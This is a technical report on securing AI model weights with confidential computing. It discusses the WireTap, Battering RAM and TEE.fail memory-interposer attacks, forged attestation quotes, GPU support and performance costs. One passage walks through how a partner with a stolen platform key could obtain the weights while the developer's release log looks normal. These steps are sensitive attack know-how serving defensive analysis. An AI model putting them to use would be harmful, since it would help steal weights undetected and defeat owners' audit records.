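The WireTap attack, made public on 30 September 2025, used a listening interposer on servers with DDR4, the older of the two memory standards in current use, to recover a key that signs SGX quotes. Intel's own verification library accepted quotes forged with this key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the hardware cost below $1,000 and the time below 45 minutes.

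WireTap then used a forged quote to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs on SGX, and received the secret that the network gives only to attested machines. A developer's key broker also releases keys based on attestation, so this is a close public precedent for stealing a data key with false evidence. WireTap concludes that such networks should restrict who can join as a trusted machine.

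Battering RAM, which also targets DDR4, uses an interposer that redirects traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. This gives the attacker a second route to protected data. KU Leuven, the researchers' university, says that the device cost less than 50 euros and that the attack needs only limited access to the motherboard. The same team published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Intel's firmware, for instance, checks for overlapping addresses at boot, before it enables TDX. Battering RAM can evade this check by creating the overlap later.

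TEE.fail followed on 28 October and extended the listening method to DDR5, which newer servers use. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system to make the processor use the monitored memory at the right moment.

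| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Interposer | Listens | Redirects | Listens |
| Technology attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker obtained | A key that signs SGX quotes | Secrets in protected memory | Intel's platform key; a signing key from a VM on AMD |

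The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, says WireTap mainly attacks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly attacks integrity. TEE.fail is the most relevant to the 200 VMs because it works on processors that support TDX. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected too, so Server 117, which has a fourth-generation Xeon, is vulnerable.

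### What a stolen Intel key does to the record

TEE.fail recovers the platform key from a single signing operation. Intel has certified this key, which is used to certify the attestation key that signs quotes. The attacker can then create their own attestation key, certify it with the stolen key and sign a quote with any contents. These steps don't require a TEE, so the attacker can do them on an ordinary laptop.

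Chuang and colleagues took a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer and presented it as if it belonged to another, which passed the check for confidential computing while their programs ran without any TEE protection. The release protocol for the 200 VMs is meant to prevent this by including the hash of the GPU report in REPORTDATA. But an attacker with the platform key also chooses REPORTDATA, and can therefore include the hash of a borrowed GPU report. The link between processor and GPU depends on measured software in the VM, and this attacker may not be running a VM at all.

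If someone used a key from server 117 in this way, the developer's log would contain the following:

| Field in the release record | What the developer would read | What might really be there |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Platform 117, firmware up to date | Any computer with the stolen key |
| Measurements | All match image 14 | Reference values copied into a false quote |
| GPUs | Eight listed identifiers, confidential mode on | Genuine reports from GPUs that do none of the work |
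| VM's public key | *pk*, as committed to in the quote | A key that the attacker created |
| Decision | Released, encrypted to *pk* | The attacker has the data key |

Rechecking the raw evidence years later would give the same result, because each signature is valid. The fresh nonce doesn't help either, since the attacker puts it in the false quote and forwards it to the GPUs.

Comparing key releases with boots and lease renewals might still expose a careless thief, but the partner could avoid detection by waiting for the next planned restart. It could then leave the approved VM switched off and run an unprotected copy of the model on the same server. That copy would answer customers' requests, and the partner would renew the lease with more false quotes. The developer would see one boot, one key release and regular renewals, as it would with a healthy VM. Signed messages confirming that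 the weights had loaded would not expose the theft either, because the partner would be producing them.

As with forged AMD reports, the attacker must steal a key from a server on the approved list. An outsider would also need fresh reports from the eight GPUs paired with that server. The partner has the servers and GPUs in the same building, so it could meet both conditions with little difficulty.

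Raising the minimum firmware version can also make a stolen key useless. The platform key depends on the security version of the firmware, so an updated server gets a new key and a new certificate. Once the developer refuses the old version, quotes that rely on the old key should fail. This stops a thief who had access only once, but anyone who still has access can extract the new key. Intel can also revoke a certificate, but somebody has to report the theft first, and Sakurai notes that revocation may take time.

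On AMD servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the cryptographic library OpenSSL while it ran in a confidential VM on a Zen 5 processor. They did not recover the key that signs attestation reports. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext did not prevent the extraction, because it hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor but not from a device on the memory connection.

An attacker might be able to recover the VM's private key *sk* by similar means. The attacker could then use *sk* and a copy of the broker's reply to get the data key, and the record would contain only the lawful release. Nobody has demonstrated this against a release of model weights, but TEE.fail describes a comparable attack on Intel. That attack took a private key directly from Secret Network's protected software and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging any attestation. Stronger protection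 for Intel's signing enclaves would therefore not be enough to prevent this kind of attack.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

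In its technical paper, Intel promises partial protection of confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against physical replay, in which an attacker puts old memory contents back. Some processors offer an additional mode that detects certain changes to memory, but it does not prevent replay either. Intel states these limits fairly precisely, so a buyer can learn them from the paper, but the more general promise of confidential computing is a problem. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. If whoever runs the chip can also open the server, that separation depends on them choosing not to attack it.

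How reasonable the exclusion is depends on the site.

#### A large cloud's data centre

Excluding physical attacks seems reasonable when the attacker is a single dishonest employee. Wombatech (2025), a technology site, calls the protections against physical and supply-chain attacks at AWS, Azure and Google extremely robust. TEE.fail requires control of the operating system as well as physical access, so a technician who replaces memory modules would need an administrator's help or stolen credentials. A large provider can assign hardware maintenance and system administration to different people and require two technicians to be present whenever a server is opened.

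The provider employs all of these people. *Proof of Cloud* assumes that the company itself would not attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation and future revenue would outweigh any gain. This assumption is sensible for most customers' data, but fear of exposure is a weaker deterrent against stealing model weights.

#### A customer's own server room

The exclusion gives little reassurance when the partner is a customer that keeps the servers on its own premises. The same small team may administer the hosts, replace the memory and control access to the room. That team could do everything TEE.fail requires for under $1,000. The customer may have no cloud business to lose, and the developer can rely only on the customer's word and a contract.

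NVIDIA's reference architecture, which is meant for such sites, still makes it harder for someone who breaks in over the network to steal the weights. A developer that thinks the customer might steal them should assume the customer can, unless someone else controls access to the room.

#### A state with access to either site

Neither the cost of the equipment nor the skill required matters to a state. Its agents could seize a server, send someone in as a contractor or order the partner to cooperate. Wombatech considers it unclear whether a government could compel a cloud provider to attack its own TEEs, and the developer cannot find out by inspecting an attestation quote.

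A state might also act before the server arrives. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract a processor's key months or years before installation and use it later. Second-hand processors are an obvious risk, but a thief could also intercept new ones during delivery. Guards at the data centre would not see the attack, and the server would arrive intact.

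### What identifies a chip

A TDX quote normally comes with Intel's certificate for the platform key. The certificate contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is unique to the processor, and a Platform Instance ID (PIID), which changes if the operator factory-resets the platform's SGX keys. AMD puts a chip identifier directly in the attestation report when the chip signs with its own key, the VCEK.

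Any of these identifiers lets the developer recognise the same machine again, but none contains an address. The attestation report would look the same if someone moved the server to another country. Daniel Genkin, one of the researchers behind WireTap and TEE.fail, told an interviewer, "We don't know where the hardware is."

The certificate for AMD's alternative signing key, the VLEK, links a report to a cloud provider but does not identify the chip. AMD manages a secret seed for each registered provider. To get a VLEK for a particular machine, the provider sends AMD the machine's chip identifier and firmware version. The firmware then signs reports with the VLEK.

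The VLEK helps against a stranger who buys a genuine AMD server and attacks it at home, because that person cannot get a VLEK in the provider's name. It helps little against the provider, which can install one on any of its AMD servers, including one in a workshop with an interposer attached. For valuable weights, the VCEK is still the better choice because it identifies the chip, and the developer can look up the chip's owner in the partner's inventory.

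An inventory connects each chip identifier to a serial number, a rack and a building. The hardware signs only the identifier, so the developer has to trust the partner for the rest. To reduce this reliance, the developer can send its own staff when the partner installs the servers. They would start each server, collect a quote on the spot and record the server's location. The developer would then know which rack each chip was in on that day, but not whether the chip was moved later.

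### Having somebody vouch for the site

Several proposals would add a signed statement about a machine's owner or location to the ordinary attestation evidence.

#### Statements by the owner

In Intel's version, the platform ownership endorsement, the owner or someone acting for the owner signs a statement that the platform with a certain PIID belongs to a named organisation. The verifier looks for the same PIID in the attestation evidence and passes the owner's name to whoever decides whether to release the key. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the IETF, defines the format.

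The endorsement adds only the owner's name. It has no field for a site, so a partner with 30 data centres could move a server among them without invalidating the endorsement. The draft also has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's software makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If the partner sold server 117 in the second year, the buyer could present a valid endorsement for another three years. To prevent this, Bronk and colleagues recommend a factory reset whenever a platform changes owner, because the reset creates a new PIID that no longer matches the endorsement. They also advise issuers to keep the validity period short, and a developer could insist on 90 days.

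Sakurai's TEE Anchor works in a similar way but covers AMD and Arm as well as Intel. An organisation issues ordinary certificates for the identifiers of its chips and can revoke them without waiting for the chip maker. On a TDX machine, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Any organisation can issue the certificates, which is the most attractive feature for the developer. The developer could issue them itself after inspecting each server, or leave this to an auditor that both sides accept.

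TEE Anchor handles keys stolen before installation less well. On Intel, it relies on the PPID, and Sakurai leaves resettable identifiers for future work. Sakurai also assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's machines. If the partner is both the organisation and the suspect, its certificate proves only that it promised to behave.

#### Evidence from the provider's hardware

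The *Proof of Cloud* paper proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which ties a confidential VM to a TPM in the cloud provider's server. The provider certifies its TPMs. A verifier compares the boot measurements in the TDX quote with those signed by the VM's virtual TPM. If the server is dedicated to one customer, the verifier can also check the hypervisor's measurements. The design is meant to defeat an attacker who runs the VM on their own hardware and presents TPM evidence from a genuine cloud server.

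This would help against someone who has stolen only an Intel key, since that key cannot sign for the provider's TPM. However, the method needs measurement registers that software can extend while a VM is running, which AMD's SEV-SNP lacks. It also doesn't suit systems with a paravisor, because the measurements of the virtual TPM and the VM then cover different components. Azure's confidential H100 machines have both an AMD processor and a paravisor, so they could not use the method in its present form. Sakurai objects that a TPM brings weaknesses of its own and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign a statement. The delay hardly matters for a VM that starts once a month. A bigger problem is that the provider issues the TPM certificates, so a dishonest provider could certify a TPM in any building.

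#### A registry with outside witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a public register of chip identifiers and the places where its members have confirmed them. Several independent organisations run the register, and a new entry needs a majority vote. The evidence for an entry can include a visit by members, a tamper-evident radio tag attached to the machine, and the TPM method.

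It is the only one of these approaches in which someone other than the owner routinely looks at the machine. Sakurai criticises it as costly and slow, which is a fair objection for a company with thousands of servers, but a few visits are a small expense for 200 servers that hold a very valuable model. A developer that does not want a public register of where its weights are could follow the same procedure and keep the results private.

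| Method | Who vouches | What the developer learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered provider | Which provider's fleet the machine belongs to | Available to cloud providers |
| Platform ownership endorsement | The owner or its agent | The owner of an Intel platform | Draft format; Intel has released software |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Which organisation manages the machine | Prototype with public code |
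| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through its TPMs | That the VM runs on the provider's server | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent members | A place that members have confirmed | Shared register for blockchain services |

Intel's tools for endorsements are still new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, an undated announcement by the Intel moderator Benny_Intel, describes a first release that only extracts identifiers. By July 2026, according to Bronk and colleagues, Intel's software could also sign endorsements and compare them with evidence. Demand has come mainly from blockchain services, where strangers supply the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, after TEE.fail, several of these services began introducing location checks and lists of approved processors.

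### Measuring distance by response time

A developer could estimate a machine's distance without relying on anyone's statement about it. A server at a known place sends a challenge and measures the time until the signed answer arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the complete exchange takes *t* milliseconds and the machine needs at least *p* milliseconds to sign, then the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

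*d* ≤ 100 × (*t* − *p*).

If *t* − *p* is 3 milliseconds, the machine is at most 300 kilometres away. The operator can delay the answer, which makes the machine look farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

The estimate depends on an accurate value of *p*. Suppose the developer expects a virtual TPM to need 300 milliseconds, but the attacker can sign almost instantly. The attacker could then hide up to 30,000 kilometres of distance, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The challenge therefore needs to be one that the VM can answer very quickly, for example with a key that it already holds in memory and has included in an earlier quote.

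Even a perfect timing measurement locates only the key used to respond, and the weights may be somewhere else. Someone with a stolen platform key could put a small computer in the right city and run the model elsewhere. Timing is also too coarse to distinguish a guarded data centre from a warehouse across the street, and it cannot reveal that a partner has opened a server without moving it.

NVIDIA's location software, which also uses response times, has the same limits. It is better suited to detecting whether GPUs have left a country, a common concern with export controls, than to protecting weights on GPUs that are where they should be. For the 200 VMs, a timing check would mainly catch a partner that had moved servers abroad without telling the developer.

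### Seals, sensors and inspections

Somebody has to open the server to fit the interposer, so physical controls address it directly. An occasional inspection is unlikely to catch someone doing this, because WireTap took less than 45 minutes and the attacker could then have removed the device. Opening a case with a numbered seal leaves a trace that inspectors can find at their next visit, unless the partner can obtain a matching replacement seal.

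Inspecting only a sample of the servers can easily miss a broken seal. If inspectors choose 20 of the 200 servers at random and one server has a broken seal, they have a 10% chance of finding it. With five broken seals, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 41%. These odds might be acceptable when looking for widespread carelessness, but a thief needs only one server. The developer should have every seal checked, or keep the weights on fewer machines.

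Sensors can shorten the time between an intrusion and its discovery. A switch in the case could send an alarm to the developer, whose broker would then refuse that server's next request. The broker should also treat a sensor that stops reporting as an alarm, because the partner controls the power and the network and could cut it off. If the partner can reset a sensor, its readings are no more reliable than the partner's own statement. Cameras and door records at the site have the same weakness unless another company runs them.

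Repairs will cause most of the alarms. TDX requires at least eight memory modules per server, according to Chuang and colleagues, so the 200 servers contain at least 1,600. If 1% of these fail each year, technicians have an innocent reason to open a server 16 times a year and handle the part that an interposer would connect to. The developer could send a witness to each repair, but it would be cheaper to remove any opened server from the release policy until someone the developer trusts has inspected it.

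After a repair on an Intel server, the inspector should check the memory slots and seal the case before watching the factory reset and recording the new PIID. A key stolen during the repair, or before the server was delivered, would then belong to an identity that the broker no longer accepts. If the partner performed the reset before the inspector sealed the case, someone could extract the new key as well.

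## Which deployments can use it, and what it costs

Remote attestation can protect weights only on an accelerator that blocks access by the host and signs a report about itself. A frontier model usually needs several accelerators at once, so it also matters whether the connections between them are encrypted. Recent NVIDIA systems meet most of these conditions. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run frontier models, did not as of early 2026.

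### NVIDIA's GPUs

An H100 holds the weights in plaintext, but its memory chips share a package with the GPU, so an attacker cannot simply insert an interposer between them. In the basic confidential mode, each VM has one GPU, whose memory is too small for a one-terabyte model.

A second mode, called protected PCIe, gives one VM all eight H100 or H200 GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. It encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but not traffic between the GPUs over NVLink. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the mode, encrypted NVLink data on this generation has to pass through each GPU's copy engine, which slows some programs, so NVIDIA changed its security model to trust the link instead.

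A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic. It adds that equipment for decoding NVLink is probably hard to get, and that the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, which might cause errors the user would notice. These obstacles would stop most technicians, but a state could overcome them. The equipment may also become easier to get, since *TEE.fail* describes a cheap way to build similar equipment for memory.

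An eavesdropper on NVLink would normally see the intermediate results that GPUs send each other, which depend on users' prompts. Each GPU normally keeps its own share of the weights, so weights would cross the link only if the software copied them from one GPU to another.

The switches handle plaintext, so a verifier has to check them too. NVIDIA says that attestation in this mode measures both the GPUs and the switches, and a developer's release policy should require both measurements. The same announcement lists AMD's Milan processors as compatible, although their root seed is no longer safe, so a developer needs its own list of acceptable processors and can't rely on NVIDIA's compatibility list.

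Some clouds also don't offer Protected PCIe. Azure's confidential H100 machines and Google's Confidential Space provide only one GPU per VM. Even where a partner offers the mode, eight H100s with 80 GB each have only 640 GB of memory in total.

#### Blackwell

Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software took longer to arrive. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode with encrypted NVLink and up to eight GPUs per VM, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month (NVIDIA, 2025) listed support for only one B200 per VM. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* later reported that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists eight-GPU servers with B200s or the newer B300s as supporting NVLink encryption.

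The 200 VMs would need this mode. Eight B200s, each with 183 GB of usable memory, have about 1.46 TB in total, enough for a 1 TB model and its working data.

Asad and Grunseid write that a B200 encrypts the contents of its memory, but NVIDIA's documents don't support this. The 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic to and from its external memory chips, but make no such statement about the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't mention encrypted memory on the B200 either. NVIDIA would have good reason to advertise this feature if it existed, so a developer should assume that weights in the B200's memory are in plaintext.

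Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks", including interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, as a goal. Two months later, TEE.fail defeated that protection for DDR5 memory.

#### Rubin and other rack-sized systems

NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack containing 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the rack as a single security domain. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, every connection in the rack encrypts data in transit. NVIDIA says the system protects GPU memory, which could mean encryption or access control.

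A developer moving to Rubin would need a verifier that accepts evidence from Vera processors, since one written for Intel or AMD processors would not work. NVIDIA would presumably certify both the processors and the GPUs. The developer would then depend on one chip maker instead of two, and a forged NVIDIA signature could be used to fake evidence for the whole machine.

It is less clear whether the earlier GB200 racks, which combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace processors, offer confidential computing. A forum reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* implies that they do. But Nertney and Mandakolathur say it requires an Intel or AMD processor, and StorageReview calls Rubin the first platform to offer it across a whole rack. The forum reply is only one sentence, so a developer should get written confirmation from NVIDIA before relying on it.

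### TPUs, Trainium and mixed fleets

Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* surveys the accelerators used by American developers in early 2026 and finds on-chip confidential computing only in NVIDIA's. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs did not yet support it and that Google might add it to its roadmap if demand grew. Google's TPUv7 has secure boot and a hardware root of trust, which help ensure that the chip runs genuine firmware but do not prevent the host from accessing the weights.

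Amazon isolates customers from one another with its Nitro platform and can attest a server's software before the server decrypts any weights, so a developer could keep a record of key releases to Trainium servers. But after each release, the weights would be on an accelerator without a protected mode of its own, and their safety would depend on a platform that Amazon designs and operates.

AMD's Instinct GPUs can communicate with a confidential VM over an encrypted and authenticated link, but the GPU has no protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat this kind of arrangement as a fallback and warn that side channels might defeat it.

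| System | Accelerators protected together | Accelerator memory | Links between accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single H100 | 1 | Plaintext, behind access controls | Not used |
| H100 or H200 server, protected PCIe | 8 | Plaintext, behind access controls | Plaintext |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 1, as of August 2025 | Encrypted | Not used |
| B200 or B300 server | 8 | No statement from NVIDIA; assume plaintext | Encrypted |
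| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | "Protected"; method not stated | Encrypted |
| Google TPU | None, as of early 2026 | No hardware encryption | No confidential mode |
| Amazon Trainium | None, as of early 2026 | No hardware encryption | No confidential mode |

These gaps affect the largest developers. Anthropic uses NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and has partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals with AMD and the chip designer Broadcom to add other hardware to its NVIDIA fleet.

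Suppose a developer runs one model on the 200 VMs and on 300 servers with unprotected accelerators. Somebody could copy the weights from one of the 300 servers even though the release record for the VMs is complete and reconciliation finds nothing wrong. A clean record for 40% of the fleet is therefore weak evidence that nobody has copied the weights.

The developer could restrict its most valuable model to protected hardware, although Jang points out that this gets harder as fleets become more varied. If the model also runs on unprotected servers, the developer should at least encrypt the weights for those servers under a separate data key and list the servers in its inventory.

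### Where the slowdown comes from

Confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's calculations. Asad and Grunseid ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, first with confidential computing and then without. They traced almost all of the slowdown to communication.

One cause of the slowdown is the encrypted command channel between the processor and the GPU. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with confidential computing off and 15.7 with it on. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and each step can require many commands. In a test with vLLM, a widely used inference program, a step took 4.51 milliseconds with confidential computing off and 6.79 with it on. About 185 commands, each delayed by about 12 microseconds, would account for the extra 2.28 milliseconds.

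Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay after a single instruction. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

Some inference programs also avoid waiting for each finished token to be copied back to the processor by starting the next step in the meantime. Confidential mode forces them to wait. Asad and Grunseid fixed this by moving the copying to a separate worker thread, but most released software did not yet include the change.

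Encrypting NVLink slows data transfers between GPUs, and software cannot remove this slowdown. Encryption reduced bandwidth between B200s by 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and small transfers took about four times as long. The overall effect depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. A developer can reduce the slowdown by splitting the model across fewer GPUs, if the model fits.

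Loading the weights is also slower, because they pass through encrypted bounce buffers. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfers to the GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. If eight GPUs simultaneously loaded an eighth of a one-terabyte model each at that slower speed, loading would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. This is negligible for a VM that restarts once a month. A newer standard, TDISP, could remove the bounce buffers by letting a GPU access the confidential VM's memory directly over an encrypted link, but the processor, GPU and driver all have to support it.

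When a model spans several servers, GPUs in different servers normally exchange data directly through their network cards. Confidential mode blocks this on current systems, so the data has to pass through the processor at each end, again using the slow encrypted path. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this effect, so their results do not apply to a model too large for eight GPUs.

### What the measurements show

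| Study | Hardware and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, switching between three models | About 31–41% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, tuned inference | About 3% |
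| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | About 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, inference | 1.0–7.5% |

The 2025 results for the H100 differ mainly because they come from different tasks. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that the performance loss shrank as batches and inputs grew, because the fixed overhead became a smaller part of the work. They also note that homomorphic encryption can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation.

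*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that alternated between three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The GPU could hold only one model at a time, so it kept loading weights through the encrypted path. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. With a 40-second deadline, the system answered 50% of requests in time in confidential mode and 70% without it. With an 80-second deadline, both figures were above 90%. A partner that loads one large model and keeps it in memory would avoid most of this slowdown.

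On Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid's 3% loss is for a model with 229 billion parameters, a 1,024-token prompt and a 2,048-token answer. With a 256-token answer the loss was 14.4%, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and that delay takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Running the same model on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss from 3% to 1.5% and still gave 94% of the throughput. A one-terabyte model could not run this way because it does not fit on four B200s.

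NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises confidential computing at up to 98% of normal speed. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on a B300 server, using inference software with patches for confidential mode. It tried 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and only two reached 98%. The average loss of speed was about 3.9% and the worst was 7.5%, so 96% would be a fairer summary.

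Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs, so both probably have an interest in reporting low figures. But both also published results less flattering than their headlines, and their figures for tuned inference are similar. A developer can reasonably plan on losing 2% to 8% with up-to-date software, and should repeat the test with its own model and typical requests.

To make up for a 3% loss, an operator of 200 servers would need about six more. If unpatched software caused a 35% loss, as it did on a single B200, the operator would need about 108 more. Keeping the inference software current therefore matters far more than choosing between most hardware options. It also means approving new images often.

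Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and some of its timing functions, because they could leak information. Without these tools, engineers have a harder time diagnosing a slow or faulty production server.

### Deployments and whom they protect

Several companies already use confidential GPUs for AI models, but often to protect users' data. *Security Model*, by the AI company Cohere, describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service that keeps customers' prompts and responses secret from both Cohere and the cloud provider. The customer's software encrypts each prompt to a key created inside the TEE and sends the prompt only after checking an attestation result from Intel Trust Authority. Cohere has published its own code so that outsiders can inspect it, but some of the underlying firmware remains closed.

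The same hardware would also make it harder for the cloud provider to read the weights. But Cohere's stated goal covers only prompts and responses, and the attestation result goes to the customer. To have evidence of where the weights were decrypted, their owner would need a separate check before each key release and a record of the outcome, and Cohere's page describes neither.

Microsoft has likewise offered OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper on Azure's confidential GPUs to keep customers' inputs private. This is meant to assure users about what happens to their recordings, whereas the developer wants to know what happened to its model, possibly months later.

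The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both interests. According to Jang, it assumes that attackers fully control every machine connected with the inference system, including the hosts that run the TEEs. That assumption fits a partner under pressure from its government. The paper describes how such a system should work, but it does not establish that Anthropic runs its models this way.

Google's Gemini models come closest to the example of the 200 VMs, because they run on confidential NVIDIA hardware in customers' own data centres. Whether Google obtains reliable evidence depends on who runs the verifier and the key broker at each site, and who can edit their logs.

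None of these descriptions includes a record of key releases or an outside audit of one. It is unclear whether any developer has let an outsider compare its release record with the machines that were supposed to receive the key.

### RAND's recommendations and developers' commitments

In May 2024, the research organisation RAND published a report on securing model weights. As Jang summarises it, the report identifies 38 ways to attack the weights, defines five security levels, and recommends the top two, SL4 and SL5, for frontier models. Confidential computing was one of only two measures on which RAND found "overwhelming agreement" among the experts it consulted, although RAND warned that the GPU technology might not yet be ready for production.

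That warning is now largely out of date. NVIDIA made confidential computing on the H100 generally available in 2024, then added the eight-GPU modes and encrypted NVLink. RAND's specific requirements for SL4 have fared less well:

| RAND's requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The TEE protects against physical attack | Not met; Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude serious physical attacks |
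| A key created in the TEE, and stored only there, encrypts the weights | Not met by ordinary key release |
| The TEE runs only specified, audited and signed code, which outputs nothing but the model's responses | Possible, if the developer audits the code and enforces a strict release policy |

The second requirement conflicts with the usual design, in which the developer creates the data key and an HSM can decrypt a stored copy of it. RAND's rule would leave no key outside the TEE for an attacker to steal. Following it literally would require a trusted machine to encrypt the weights separately for each of the 200 VMs, and again after every restart unless the VM had sealed its key. Operators of large deployments are unlikely to accept this much extra work, but a developer that uses ordinary key release should not claim that its system meets RAND's SL4.

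OpenAI and Google DeepMind both endorsed confidential computing for accelerators in May 2024. An OpenAI blog post put it first in a list of security measures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included TPUs with confidential computing in its highest security level, at which people generally could not access the weights even by working together. Seventeen months later, the Google representative at the workshop said that TPUs still lacked the feature.

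Both documents are more than two years old and describe what the companies thought necessary then, which may differ from what they have since built. OpenAI's promise to partner nations that it will approve all access to its models is closer to a testable commitment. But to test it, an outsider would need to see the release record and the list of machines that hold the weights.

Developers have had little official guidance on what to disclose. As of early 2026, the hardware security series from NIST, the US standards agency, covered TEEs on processors but not on accelerators. A developer could still publish a few useful facts without helping an attacker much: the share of its servers that receive keys only after attestation, whether the partner can change the release policy, and how many key releases in the past year the developer could not match with a boot.
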